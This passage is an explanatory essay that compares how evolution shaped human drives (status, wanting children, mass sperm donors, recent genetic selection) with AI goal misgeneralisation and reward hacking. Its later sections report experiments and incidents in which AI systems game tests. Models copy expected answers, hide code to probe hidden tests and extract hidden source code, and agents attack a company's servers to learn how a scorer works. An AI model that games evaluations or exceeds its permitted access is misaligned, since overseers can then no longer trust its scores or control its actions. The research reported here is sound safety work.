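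Hanson uses water to illustrate the general problem. If water always had the same smell and the same feel, ancestors who recognised it by either would have done equally well, and the difference would matter only when people met something with the smell but not the feel. Absolute and relative wealth would be two such cues. The idea is ingenious, but Hanson also uses it to explain longer lives, less violence, more schooling and declining church attendance, which makes it difficult to test against any one of these trends. He later pointed out that his account of small families requires people to have many children once they do become king or queen, so he has to suppose that modern people never meet the cues by which ancient kings recognised their status. He suggests that these may be signs of local dominance, such as having people nearby who take one's orders.

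### Tyre's counter-example

Eli Tyre, a contributor to the discussion forum LessWrong, draws a more hopeful lesson from the same behaviour. In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, he accepts that evolution did badly at making people want inclusive fitness, but argues that it did very well at making many of them want status. The signs of status vary enormously between cultures, but people reliably learn the ones used where they grow up. They recognise and pursue status in the form of money, technical skill, scientific citations or military success, and make plans to gain it, sometimes lasting decades, in careers that did not exist in the ancestral environment. In his view the drive kept working in a technological civilisation, unlike sexual desire, which people could satisfy while using a condom.

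After many readers objected, Tyre called the post badly written and restated his point more narrowly. He had believed, as many others did, that evolution could never have made people want inclusive fitness directly, because it could only attach desire to things close to the senses, such as a sweet taste or an attractive body. On that view, human goals could be expected to go astray when conditions changed. Symons's example of men's attraction to visible signs of youth fits the view well. A man who learns that a beautiful woman is infertile usually still finds her beautiful, so his desire follows the visible signs rather than her fertility.

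Tyre says he could not write a similar list for status. If people wanted only certain looks or gestures from those around them, they would not work for a reputation on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. He infers that evolution can, in some circumstances, make an abstract concept into a long-term goal that people use their whole intelligence to pursue. He now considers one explanation of evolution's failure with humans wrong or at least incomplete, but he does not claim that evolution succeeded or that AI alignment is easy.

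### The target and the arrow

In a footnote, Tyre raised the worry that his own argument might be like painting a target around an arrow that has already landed. If "status" just means whatever people now compete for, then people will seem to have kept the goal perfectly, however far their desires have moved.

Another participant in the discussion of Tyre's post also thinks the concept of status was fitted to human behaviour. Grooming is a mark of status among some primates, but learning this did not make him want others to groom him. In his view, people pursue *human* status, a concept that developed alongside the desires it describes. If their genes had given them slightly different desires, they would have used the word "status" for whatever satisfied those. He still accepts that evolution produced agents that kept pursuing an abstract goal after their circumstances changed hugely, and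 he counts this as a small piece of evidence against one of the many reasons for pessimism about AI.

A fairer test would use a definition of status chosen without looking at modern ambitions. The nearest available is von Rueden and Jaeggi's, relative access to contested resources and particularly to deference, although they too were familiar with modern ambitions when they wrote it. By this definition, a surgeon or a politician gains status. Someone who spends years improving a video-game character that nobody else sees does not, and neither does a fan who takes pride in a football team's victories, since nobody defers to the fan. An anonymous writer with thousands of online admirers gets the admiration but perhaps few of the resources. The goal has therefore partly carried over to modern life, but how far is unknown.

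One reader distinguished four properties that Tyre had treated as one. What people want can depend on how they understand the world, and they can plan for years to get it. Much more rarely, a person's many motives serve a single purpose, or that purpose matches an independently defined target such as fitness. The reader thinks status-seeking mostly has the first two properties, as does the wish for a family, since people also plan for years to have children. The essay *Thou Art Godshatter* was mainly about the other two, and the example of status does little to contradict what it says about them.

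### Byrnes's approval reward

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has tried to explain how status-seeking could arise without an inherited concept of status. In *Social status part 2/2*, he proposes that people have an innate drive to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared, which correspond roughly to prestige and dominance. He sees no need for a separate drive to lead, because these two are often enough to make someone try to lead. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he describes the wish to be liked or admired as nearly universal and strongest towards people whom one likes and admires in turn. He considers this wish closely related to status-seeking but not identical to it.

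It is hard to explain how genes could build a wish to be admired. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint by Byrnes, divides the brain into a part that learns from experience, including the cortex, and a part whose workings are genetically specified, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. A newborn's cortex has no concept of admiration yet, and genes cannot specify in advance which pattern of brain activity will come to represent "Ahmed admires me". They must therefore act on the right pattern indirectly.

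Byrnes suggests that they do so through compassion. People use much the same concept of happiness for themselves and for others, so a brain that rewards its owner's happiness can also come to reward Ahmed's. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* adds that this reaction tends to be strongest when Ahmed is thinking about the brain's owner, for example when he has just turned and made eye contact. The wish for Ahmed to feel pleasure then becomes a wish for him to feel pleasure when he thinks about *me*. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes calls the result "Approval Reward". Learning extends it from faces to similar situations such as messages and upvotes, which would explain Tyre's internet forums.

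On this account, a boy can want to sit with the popular children at lunch and dream of becoming a film star without having any concept that connects the two wishes. His brain marks each imagined future as desirable when he thinks of it. Tyre answers that people reach prestige from so many starting points that some underlying concept probably guides their planning. Outward behaviour is unlikely to settle the question, because a single concept and a shared reward would both produce ambitious people.

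The account is still a sketch, as its title indicates. A reader objected that a reward for approval can keep a custom going but could not have started it, and Byrnes responded with a revised model in which social patterns first arise from other causes. He also agrees that approval and status can diverge, and mentions that people might become addicted to flattering digital companions. Such a companion would make people feel admired without anyone admiring them, much as sucralose provides sweetness without sugar. If many people preferred it to human company, that would be strong evidence that the feeling had been the goal.

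Byrnes also argues that evolution could have instilled only some goals by this method. It works for approval because another person's pleasure has a counterpart in one's own, and because eye contact provides a moment to reward it. Inclusive fitness has no such counterpart or moment. So Tyre is right that human goals can reach well beyond the senses, but his example does not show that evolution could have given people arbitrary abstract goals.

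### A durable goal that nobody chose

Other critics pointed out that status was only ever a proxy for what selection favoured. If an AI persistently pursued a goal its developers did not intend, they would not count its persistence as a success. Almost any system with goals will show some lasting pattern in them, and the difficulty is choosing that pattern beforehand.

The evidence on children partly supports this objection. The association between status and surviving children was modest even in nonindustrial societies, and in rich countries it has been negative, absent and positive at different times. People nonetheless give up time, sleep and sometimes the chance of a family for status. Status may still track fitness to some extent in modern Sweden, but that depends on contraception, wages and childcare, not on what people intend when they seek promotion.

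The case of status therefore weakens the expectation that a trained AI system's goals will be a set of crude reactions that fail in unfamiliar conditions, since a proxy drive can stay recognisable and draw on planning over a lifetime. But Tyre's example also makes it easier to imagine a system that pursues a mistaken goal coherently and finds new ways to reach it in places its developers never tested. Such a system is more dangerous than one that merely becomes confused. The example offers some hope only if developers can attach a goal to the concept they want. They may have more ways to do that than a genome, which on Byrnes's account had to work through feelings that people already had.

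## Wanting and caring for children

The wish for children and the tenderness that makes adults care for them are the human drives most closely tied to fitness. A promotion or a good meal may never lead to descendants, but someone raising their own child already has one. These drives should therefore be the most likely to still work as they did in the ancestral environment. To some extent they do, since people go through years of medical treatment to have a baby. But most people who could feed a large family want only about two children, and hardly any men donate sperm, the easiest way to have hundreds.

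### Attachment to babies

A newborn human can't walk, feed itself or cling to its mother, and it depends on adults for years. Parents who felt nothing for their babies would have lost many of them. In 1943 the Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that features such as a large head, round cheeks and big eyes set low in the face make adults feel tender towards a baby. Attachment then grows as adults feed, carry and comfort the child.

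Adults respond to a baby's appearance and to contact with it, and cannot sense whether it shares their genes. For most of the past this hardly mattered, because a woman knew which baby she had given birth to, and the other babies around her usually belonged to relatives. Modern hospitals have occasionally sent parents home with the wrong baby. These parents have often noticed nothing for years and stayed attached to the child after a test revealed the mistake.

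### How many children people want

For decades, pollsters in Europe and North America have asked people how many children would be ideal, and the average answer has usually been slightly above two. The total fertility rate is about 1.4 in the European Union and 1.6 in the United States, so people there have roughly half a child fewer than they say they would like. Some start too late, never find a partner or cannot afford another child. But people can state an ideal without trying to reach it, and they often lower it as they get older. Some people also have more children than they wanted, which the average doesn't show.

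If everyone had the number of children they consider ideal, the population would only just replace itself. Populations that do not limit births average six children per woman, compared with about 1.5 today. Most of that drop is therefore because people want fewer children, and only about half a child is because they have fewer than they want.

Humans may have evolved a strong attachment to babies but only a modest wish to have them. Sexual desire was enough to produce the next baby, so selection would have favored caring for existing babies much more than longing for new ones. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why parents will do almost anything for two children yet feel no great urge to have a third.

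### Treatment, adoption and pets

Some modern technology directly helps people have the children they want. The blogger dynomight notes in *Indirect lessons from human alignment* that people are often extremely systematic about becoming parents, freezing eggs and sperm and putting up with difficult fertility treatment. Since 1978, more than ten million babies have been born from eggs fertilised in a laboratory. Our ancestors had no such method, but people quickly used it to satisfy an old desire. Dynomight adds that one can imagine a species that invents birth control and then stops having babies, but that humans are very far from that.

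Egg freezing has a less certain effect. A woman who freezes eggs at 32 can try to conceive with them at 40, when her remaining eggs would be much less likely to produce a baby. But the option may encourage her to wait, and most women who have frozen their eggs have not yet used them.

Couples who cannot conceive with their own eggs or sperm sometimes use a donor's. If the egg is a donor's, the mother gives birth to a child who is not genetically related to her, so the child adds nothing to her fitness. Couples usually try their own eggs and sperm first, which suggests that many want a genetic connection. Those who then use a donor seem to want a child to raise more than they want that connection.

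Adoption by strangers takes this further, because neither parent is related to the child and Hamilton's rule therefore predicts that they won't make sacrifices for it. The rule can explain adoption in many Pacific island societies, where adopters have usually been relatives of the child, but in rich countries many adopters are unrelated to the child. The loss of fitness may still be small, because many couples adopt only after learning that they cannot have children.

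People give pets some of the same care. Dogs and cats have several of the features on Lorenz's list, and some owners call themselves their pet's parents. More American households now have a dog than a child under 18. This does not show that dogs replace children, since many owners have already raised a family or will later.

People seem to be choosier about substitutes for children than about substitutes for sugar. A reader of dynomight's essay says that most people would happily eat sweets without calories, but would be horrified to raise a fake child or take a pill to feel a parent's emotions. The reader suspects that humans evolved a general aversion to substitutes in certain important areas. A simpler explanation is that parents want their child to be well, and a pill doesn't give them a child. Nobody has tested either explanation, because no convincing artificial child is on sale.

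### Sperm donors with hundreds of children

Someone who wanted only to spread their genes would behave very differently from an ordinary parent. Dynomight argues that such a person should forget about friends, work and family life, and donate sperm or eggs to as many people as possible. Donating is far easier for men, because a woman has to inject hormones for about ten days and then have a minor operation, which typically yields ten to fifteen eggs.

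A Dutchman known in his country's press as Jonathan M. shows how many children a man can father by donating sperm. According to The Washington Times (2023), he began donating in 2007 and gave sperm to at least 11 Dutch clinics. Stichting Donorkind, a foundation for children conceived with donated sperm or eggs, states in a legal summons that by 2017 he was known to have 102 children in the Netherlands alone. Dutch clinics blacklisted him, but he went on donating abroad and privately. Between 2015 and 2018 he also used a Danish sperm bank that posts semen to private addresses in other countries.

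On 28 April 2023 a court in The Hague ordered a sperm donor to stop donating. He had misled prospective parents about how many children he already had, according to NewsNation's *Dutch court bans sperm donor who fathered at least 550*. Medical Xpress' *Dutch court orders semen donor to stop after 550 children* (2023) reports that the judges put the number at between 550 and 600, against a guideline of no more than 25 children in 12 families. Stichting Donorkind, which was suing him, mentions estimates of 3,000 worldwide but attributes them to others.

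In March 2026 a Quebec judge temporarily barred a father and son from donating sperm, after a woman who had used sperm from both men sued them. Court documents link one of the men to more than 450 children and the other to more than 160, according to MTL Blog's *2 men who allegedly fathered over 600 kids just got banned* (2026).

A man who carries a rare gene variant passes it to half his children on average, so a man with 550 children passes on 275 copies, compared with one for a man with two children. Suppose a variant led one in a thousand men who carried it to donate sperm on this scale, while everyone else had two children. Male carriers would then average 0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × 550, or about 2.55 children. Women who carried the variant would have no extra children, so its overall advantage would be about 14% per generation. That would be exceptionally strong selection, and dynomight calls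 the pressure on any such genes "astronomical".

This advantage could not last if many men became mass donors. Each woman who wants donor sperm needs only one donor at a time, so a man who fathers 550 children mostly takes the place of other donors and adds few births. Governments and clinics also have reasons to set limits. Advocates for the Dutch children argued in court that the fear of accidental incest hampers the children's relationships, according to DW's *Dutch court orders sperm donor to stop after 550 children* (2023). Half-siblings who grew up apart lack the childhood cue that normally prevents attraction. *Regulering in Nederland van massadonatie in internationale context*, a Dutch law-journal article, mentions another mass donor who carried a mutation that can cause cancer.

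Few men donate sperm, and limits on the number of children per donor do not explain why, because even 25 children would be more than ten times the usual number and would take some visits to a clinic. Clinics in many countries struggle to find enough donors, and those who donate mostly say they want to help childless people or earn some money. Donation provides almost nothing that human drives respond to, since it involves no sexual partner and the donor sees no pregnancy and holds no baby. Ancestral men could not donate, so selection could not have given them a desire to do it, and modern men do not acquire that desire when they learn how many children they could have.

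### Which genetic variants go with more children

Selection has not stopped. People who have more children under modern conditions will pass on more of whatever genetic variants helped them do so, and over enough generations this could bring human motives back into line with fitness. Mills and Mathieson (2022) explain in *The challenge of detecting recent natural selection in human populations* that most earlier methods could detect selection only over thousands of years, but very large genetic databases now let researchers look for it over decades.

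Much of this work concerns schooling. Thousands of genetic variants are each weakly associated with how long people stay in education, and researchers add them up into a single number for each person, called a polygenic score. The score is a poor predictor of any one person's schooling. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, used a score that accounted for only 3.74% of the differences in schooling among Icelanders. But Iceland has almost complete family trees, so they could compare the scores of 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975 with the number of children each had.

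Women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men had 0.054 fewer. The difference came mainly from births at young ages. When the researchers left out children born to mothers aged 21 or younger, the association among women disappeared. Women with high scores had fewer children in their twenties but more after 30.

Time spent in education does not fully explain this result, because women with higher scores had fewer children even among those who left school after the compulsory ten years. Kong and colleagues suggest that the score partly measures a tendency to plan ahead and delay gratification. If so, selection in Iceland has been favouring earlier births, and perhaps less planning, which is not the same as favouring a stronger wish for children. It also means parents who chose embryos for high education scores, to give a child a better start,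 would slightly reduce their expected number of grandchildren.

The effect on the population is small. Each parent passes on half of their variants, so women's contribution to the change in one generation is half of 0.084 divided by 2.84 (their average number of children), which is 0.015 standard deviations. The same calculation for men gives 0.010. At about 29 years per generation, the average score falls by nearly 0.009 standard deviations per decade. People with high scores also have their children later, which raises the decline to about 0.010 per decade. At that rate, a fall of one standard deviation would take about a thousand years.

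*When genes and environment disagree* (Courtiol, Tropf and Mills, 2016) discusses Beauchamp's similar evidence from the United States. Among roughly 20,000 Americans born between 1931 and 1953, selection was reducing schooling by about one and a half months per generation, while actual schooling rose by far more. *Evidence of directional and stabilizing selection in contemporary humans* (Sanjak, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2017) reports selection in Britain on genetic variants associated with women's age at first birth.

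Results for men are less consistent. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection on education ran in opposite directions in men and women, as did several studies of Nordic population registers. This fits the Swedish figures in which richer men have more children. In the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, however, both men and women with more schooling had fewer children, though genetic predisposition for education reduced the number only in men. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* concludes that the evidence on education and income is conflicting, and that researchers know little about selection in African and Asian populations.

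### Whether large families will return

In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, Collins and Page (2018) ask what would happen if selection acted on the number of children itself. They start from twin and family studies, which suggest that genetic differences account for 20 to 40% of the variation in family size in countries where birth rates have fallen. In Denmark the figure was close to zero before the fall. They argue that selection had removed most of the variation that mattered under the old conditions, and that contraception and new ways of life then exposed genetic differences that had previously had little effect on births.

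If five women have one child each and five have three, the average woman has two children. But 15 of the 20 children grow up in families with three children, so the average child comes from a family with 2.5. Children therefore come disproportionately from parents inclined to have larger families, and if they inherit part of that inclination, the next generation will have more children than the last.

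Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts. Under it, the average child's family is always one child larger than the average woman's. They assume that 30% of this difference is inherited, so the birth rate rises by 0.3 children per woman each generation. A country with a birth rate of 1.5 would reach 1.8 in 30 years and 2.1 in 60. They add this increase to the United Nations' population model, in which low birth rates otherwise settle around a long-term average, and get the following median forecasts for 2095–2100.

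| Region | Births per woman, UN-style model | Births per woman, with inherited fertility |
|---|---|---|
| World | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |

The forecast assumes that no new custom or technology will push births down again. Collins and Page acknowledge that this may be wrong, for example if virtual reality becomes attractive enough to replace human company. But they also argue that people in rich countries already have almost complete control over their fertility and very low child mortality. Anything that lowers births further would therefore have to be new to the people who still have large families.

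Demographers replied in 2022 that inherited fertility need not bring population growth back. In their example, each woman in a group has 1.2 daughters, and 80% of those daughters keep the group's preference for large families. A hundred women therefore have 120 daughters, of whom only 96 have large families. Without newcomers, the group shrinks even though its birth rate is above replacement. In the full example, women outside the group have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of those daughters join it. The whole population still shrinks by a little over 1% per generation.

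The demographers also gave evidence that high-fertility groups are having fewer children. Fertility was falling in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, which together account for about 60% of the world's births. Religious Americans still have larger families than other Americans, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than those born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

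Both arguments can be true. Because fitness is relative, variants that lead to larger families can become more common in a shrinking population, as long as their carriers have more children than other people do. Selection might then strengthen the wish for children for many generations while the population shrank. The reply shows that inherited fertility does not guarantee growth, but it does not settle whether some group will eventually have both large families and children who stay in it.

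### How fast genes and customs change

Customs and technology have changed much faster than genes. Kong and colleagues estimated that the full set of genetic variants associated with schooling, most of which their score missed, might be lowering average IQ by 0.3 points per decade. They assumed that the unmeasured variants affect births and IQ in the same way as the measured ones. Between 1932 and 1978, average IQ scores rose about ten times as fast, by about 3 points per decade, for reasons other than genetic change.

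In Collins and Page's model, selection raises the birth rate by 0.3 children per woman each generation, or about 0.01 a year. Taiwan's rate fell by 0.19 in 2025 alone. Part of that fall was probably people postponing births, but a few years of changed custom can still outweigh decades of selection.

Selection has its largest effects when conditions stay similar for a long time. Gene variants that let adults digest milk became common because herding peoples have kept drinking it since the Neolithic, and selection has favoured the variants throughout. The first contraceptive pill appeared little more than two generations ago, and since then laboratory fertilisation, egg freezing and sperm sent by post have changed which people have children.

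## AI systems that learned a correlate of the intended goal

Researchers can't rerun human evolution with sucralose in the ancestral diet to see whether people would end up with a different sweet tooth, but they can do something close to that with AI by training an agent, changing one feature of its surroundings, training another and comparing the two. Several groups have used such experiments to look for the pattern that Soares and Yudkowsky see in humans, where an agent comes to pursue something that only accompanied the goal.

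Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning. A program tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what it achieves. Gradient descent then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the simple video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels. Only the coin gave a reward, and it was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

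The reward was correct, but fetching the coin and running to the right earned the same reward in every training level. Hubinger and colleagues had imagined a similar case two years earlier, using mazes with red doors.

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. An agent can also fail in new conditions by losing its skill and getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues distinguish these failures by asking whether an agent's path is more probable if it is heading for some goal or if it is following fixed reactions. They tested the method on paths they had constructed in a small grid. It gave a probability above 99.9% that a walker was goal-directed when it headed for the goal's old position, and about 7% when the walker had memorised a single route and wandered at random after starting elsewhere.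 The calculation becomes impractical in complex environments, so in CoinRun they inferred the agent's goal from its behaviour.

An agent that runs to the end of a level might be trying to go right, or to reach the wall where the coin used to be. To tell these apart, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Two parts of one agent had learned different correlates of the coin, so a trained network may not have a single goal for researchers to find. The experiments also did not test whether the agent searches through plans to pursue its own objective, as a mesa-optimiser would.

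This kind of failure can be hard to detect from success rates. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, and the standard agent's small advantage may have come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Sucralose is the closest human case. Sweet food gave foragers energy, just as reaching the end of the level got the agent the coin. Both correlations held until conditions changed. But the agent had no model of what its designers wanted, whereas many people know that sucralose contains no energy and enjoy it anyway. The experiment is good evidence that gradient descent can produce an agent that pursues a correlate of the intended goal, but it gives no evidence about whether an agent that understood the intended goal would adopt it.

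### Levels that separate the coin from the corner

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test, and more variation helped further. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went for it wherever it was. The problem was harder to fix in mazes, where an agent trained to find cheese near the upper right corner kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

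*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few unusual training levels may not be enough to teach an AI the intended goal. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.999, and one that looks for the cheese averages 1. Training rarely finds the very best behaviour, and if it stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can produce the mouse that runs to the corner. The paper proves that this can happen but doesn't show how often it will.

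One remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. This shortfall is called regret. A mouse that always runs to the corner has a regret of 0 in the 999 levels where the cheese is there and a regret of 1 in the level where it isn't, so training keeps returning to that level. A mouse whose regret is at most 0.01 in every level cannot be ignoring the cheese in any of them.

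The experiments used three maze games and varied the share of training levels that distinguished the two goals from 0.001% to 10%. With standard training, the agents pursued the wrong goal in two of the games until the share reached about 10%, and in the third until about 1%. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The most advanced method worked at every share tested when it had the exact best score for each level. Without that score, it did worse than standard training in the most complex game because it estimated the regret badly. The methods also need a correct reward in the levels that distinguish the goals, and a way to find or create those levels.

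Developers can create the unusual case in advance if they think of it, whereas natural selection worked only on conditions that our ancestors met. The CoinRun failure is therefore easier to prevent than its human counterpart.

### Which correlate an agent learns

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test levels reversed this ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys shown in its inventory display, much as the jewel beetles kept trying to mate with a bottle.

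The agent's surplus keys are like honey available at every meal. Taking everything available served the goal while supply was short, and stopped serving it only when supply became abundant. But a person who eats a lot of honey eventually feels full, while nothing in the agent's training had taught it to stop collecting keys.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied on a larger scale which correlates agents learn. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them first on one object and then on another. They then had each agent choose between two objects, in 276 pairs that included colours and shapes it had never seen. Training had never rewarded the agents for choosing one of two objects over the other, yet their preferences were orderly. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each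 agent, based on some of that agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object it would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

These agents usually relied more on shape than on colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in one of their mazes, where an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The correlate an agent learns evidently depends on details of the network and the task that a designer may not think important.

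Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, and could stop an agent from learning to value the features of the new object. Human ancestors similarly kept their old appetites after they became able to plan, though the likeness is loose. Unlike the peacock's tail, these preferences were predictable. Brown and Young predicted them quite accurately from the order and content of training, using a model with only a few adjustable numbers. They first had to fit the model to other agents with similar training, and nobody knows whether this would work for anything as complex as a language model.

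Language models also bring associations from their training into new tasks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that always succeeded in mazes where it needed a key to open a door, but was still influenced by useless objects that looked like goals. The paper suggests that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions.

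### When the measure itself is wrong

In CoinRun, the reward was correct but the training levels were too alike. In reward hacking, a system scores well on its training or test measure without doing the intended task, because the measure is flawed. For example, developers might reward a model for writing code that passes a set of tests, and the model could pass them all with a useless program by copying the expected answers into its code. This failure is present during training and visible to anyone who reads the code, whereas someone watching the CoinRun agent in training would have seen nothing wrong. Langosco and colleagues also point out that a reward hacker still scores highly on the reward, while an agent that has misgeneralised its goal scores badly.

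The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates the two problems in much the same way. Its example of a faulty measure is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no more likely to be right. Other writers merge the two problems. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) counts both the measure and the training data as parts of a single proxy for the true objective, which makes the coin and the faulty tests two examples of one problem.

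The comparison with humans works better if reward hacking is kept separate from learning a correlate of the intended goal. An AI system can pass a set of tests without doing the intended task. Reward hacking has no equivalent in the relationship between natural selection and people, because a gene cannot score well on fitness without becoming more common. The nearest equivalent is inside a person, whose liking for sweetness serves as a rough measure of food. A very sweet drink with no calories scores highly on that measure.

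### Reward hacking in language models

There are now so many examples of reward hacking in language models that some people consider the comparison with evolution unnecessary. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model, on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. They then tested it on tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that it could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, its cheating rate rose from 3% before training to 38% after.

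A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks might also start to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of this possibility in the kind of reinforcement learning it uses for its products. According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the study showed that reward hacking learned under one system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) can persist under prompts that explicitly forbid it.

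In other studies, learning to cheat led to less misconduct of other kinds. Khursheed and colleagues' model showed almost none of the most serious kinds after it learned to cheat. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking. It scored 0% on the main measure of misconduct, but some of its behaviour was worse, and a pattern of internal activity associated with a toxic character became stronger. These experiments used different models and training methods, so they show that learning to cheat can lead to other misconduct, but not that it usually does.

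ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins is an unplanned example of a rewarded behavior spreading beyond the setting it was trained in. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company unknowingly gave high rewards for metaphors about creatures when training a "Nerdy" personality. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions. A feedback loop in training carried the habit into other modes, and OpenAI later removed the faulty reward.

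The reward for goblins was a mistake from the beginning, and the habit then spread to conversations where nobody had meant to encourage it. People's tenderness towards babies extends to pets in a similar way. But that tenderness did serve fitness when it was directed at babies, whereas the goblins never served any purpose OpenAI had.

Zhao and colleagues studied when a trained habit spreads beyond the prompt it was learned under. They trained two small language models to show one of four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and reward hacking, under one of 15 system prompts, for a total of 120 trained models. Habits learned under a general prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" tended to appear everywhere, while those learned under a prompt that gave the model a very different character tended to stay with that prompt. Before training, the researchers measured how far each prompt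 moved the model's internal activity from its usual state. This distance predicted how narrowly the habit would spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

Even when a model reward hacks almost constantly, the behavior may be confined to the conditions in which the model learned it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) added a sentence to the training prompt telling models that they could pass the test by using a loophole. Two models then exploited it nearly 100% of the time. Without that sentence, the cheating almost disappeared. The models had apparently learned to cheat mainly when told about the loophole. Natural selection cannot attach instructions like this to a drive.

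### Cheating on a test of ability

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, detected cheating on its software tasks more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer.

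The estimate of the model's ability depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR writes that this did not change its conclusions.

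The gap between the test score and the task opened as soon as the model began the test. METR's results do not show what the model's goal was, because a model trying to finish its tasks by any available means would cheat, and so would one trying to get a high score for its own sake. In July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, METR found that they seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

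A model that wanted the score itself would have adopted its training objective too literally, whereas most people never adopted genetic fitness as a goal. The human equivalent would be a man who donated sperm to hundreds of families in order to spread his genes. An AI that cheats because it wants the score supports worries about badly chosen measures more than it supports the argument from evolution.

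### Training that lasted and training that gave way

Other experiments test whether good behaviour survives later training that rewards the opposite. Khursheed and colleagues first taught gpt-oss-20b a constitution of five rules. Three were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were preferences for America and for certain cheeses, included because they are easy to measure. The researchers then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems.

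Without the constitution, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models that had learned the constitution reached 60% in the same time, and after 120 steps they gave harmful answers about as often as the model without it. In 92% of these cases, their written reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the model without the constitution.

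The results for cheating were more mixed. The models with the constitution still learned to cheat at programming, and automatic monitors caught fewer of their cheats. But on written tasks unlike those in training, they cheated about half as often as the model without the constitution, and they mostly kept their preference for the listed cheeses. The experiment used one small model, and the training was deliberately extreme.

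Khursheed and colleagues also review earlier work in which good behaviour held up better. The effects of training against scheming, for example, weakened only slightly when a model was further trained for ability. They suggest that these effects may persist because the later rewards did not favour the opposite behaviour. But they cite a study in which a small amount of conflicting training data erased the effects of earlier alignment training.

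Selection takes many generations to change a human drive, whereas 120 training steps were enough to overcome this model's rule against harm. Developers can therefore correct or spoil a trained system much faster than selection can change a species.

Several methods reduce reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty during reinforcement learning for departing from a reference character. This cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they evaluated, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restricted changes to the network's parameters to directions seen in training without cheating. This delayed the model's use of shortcuts in maths problems and better preserved its performance on the task.

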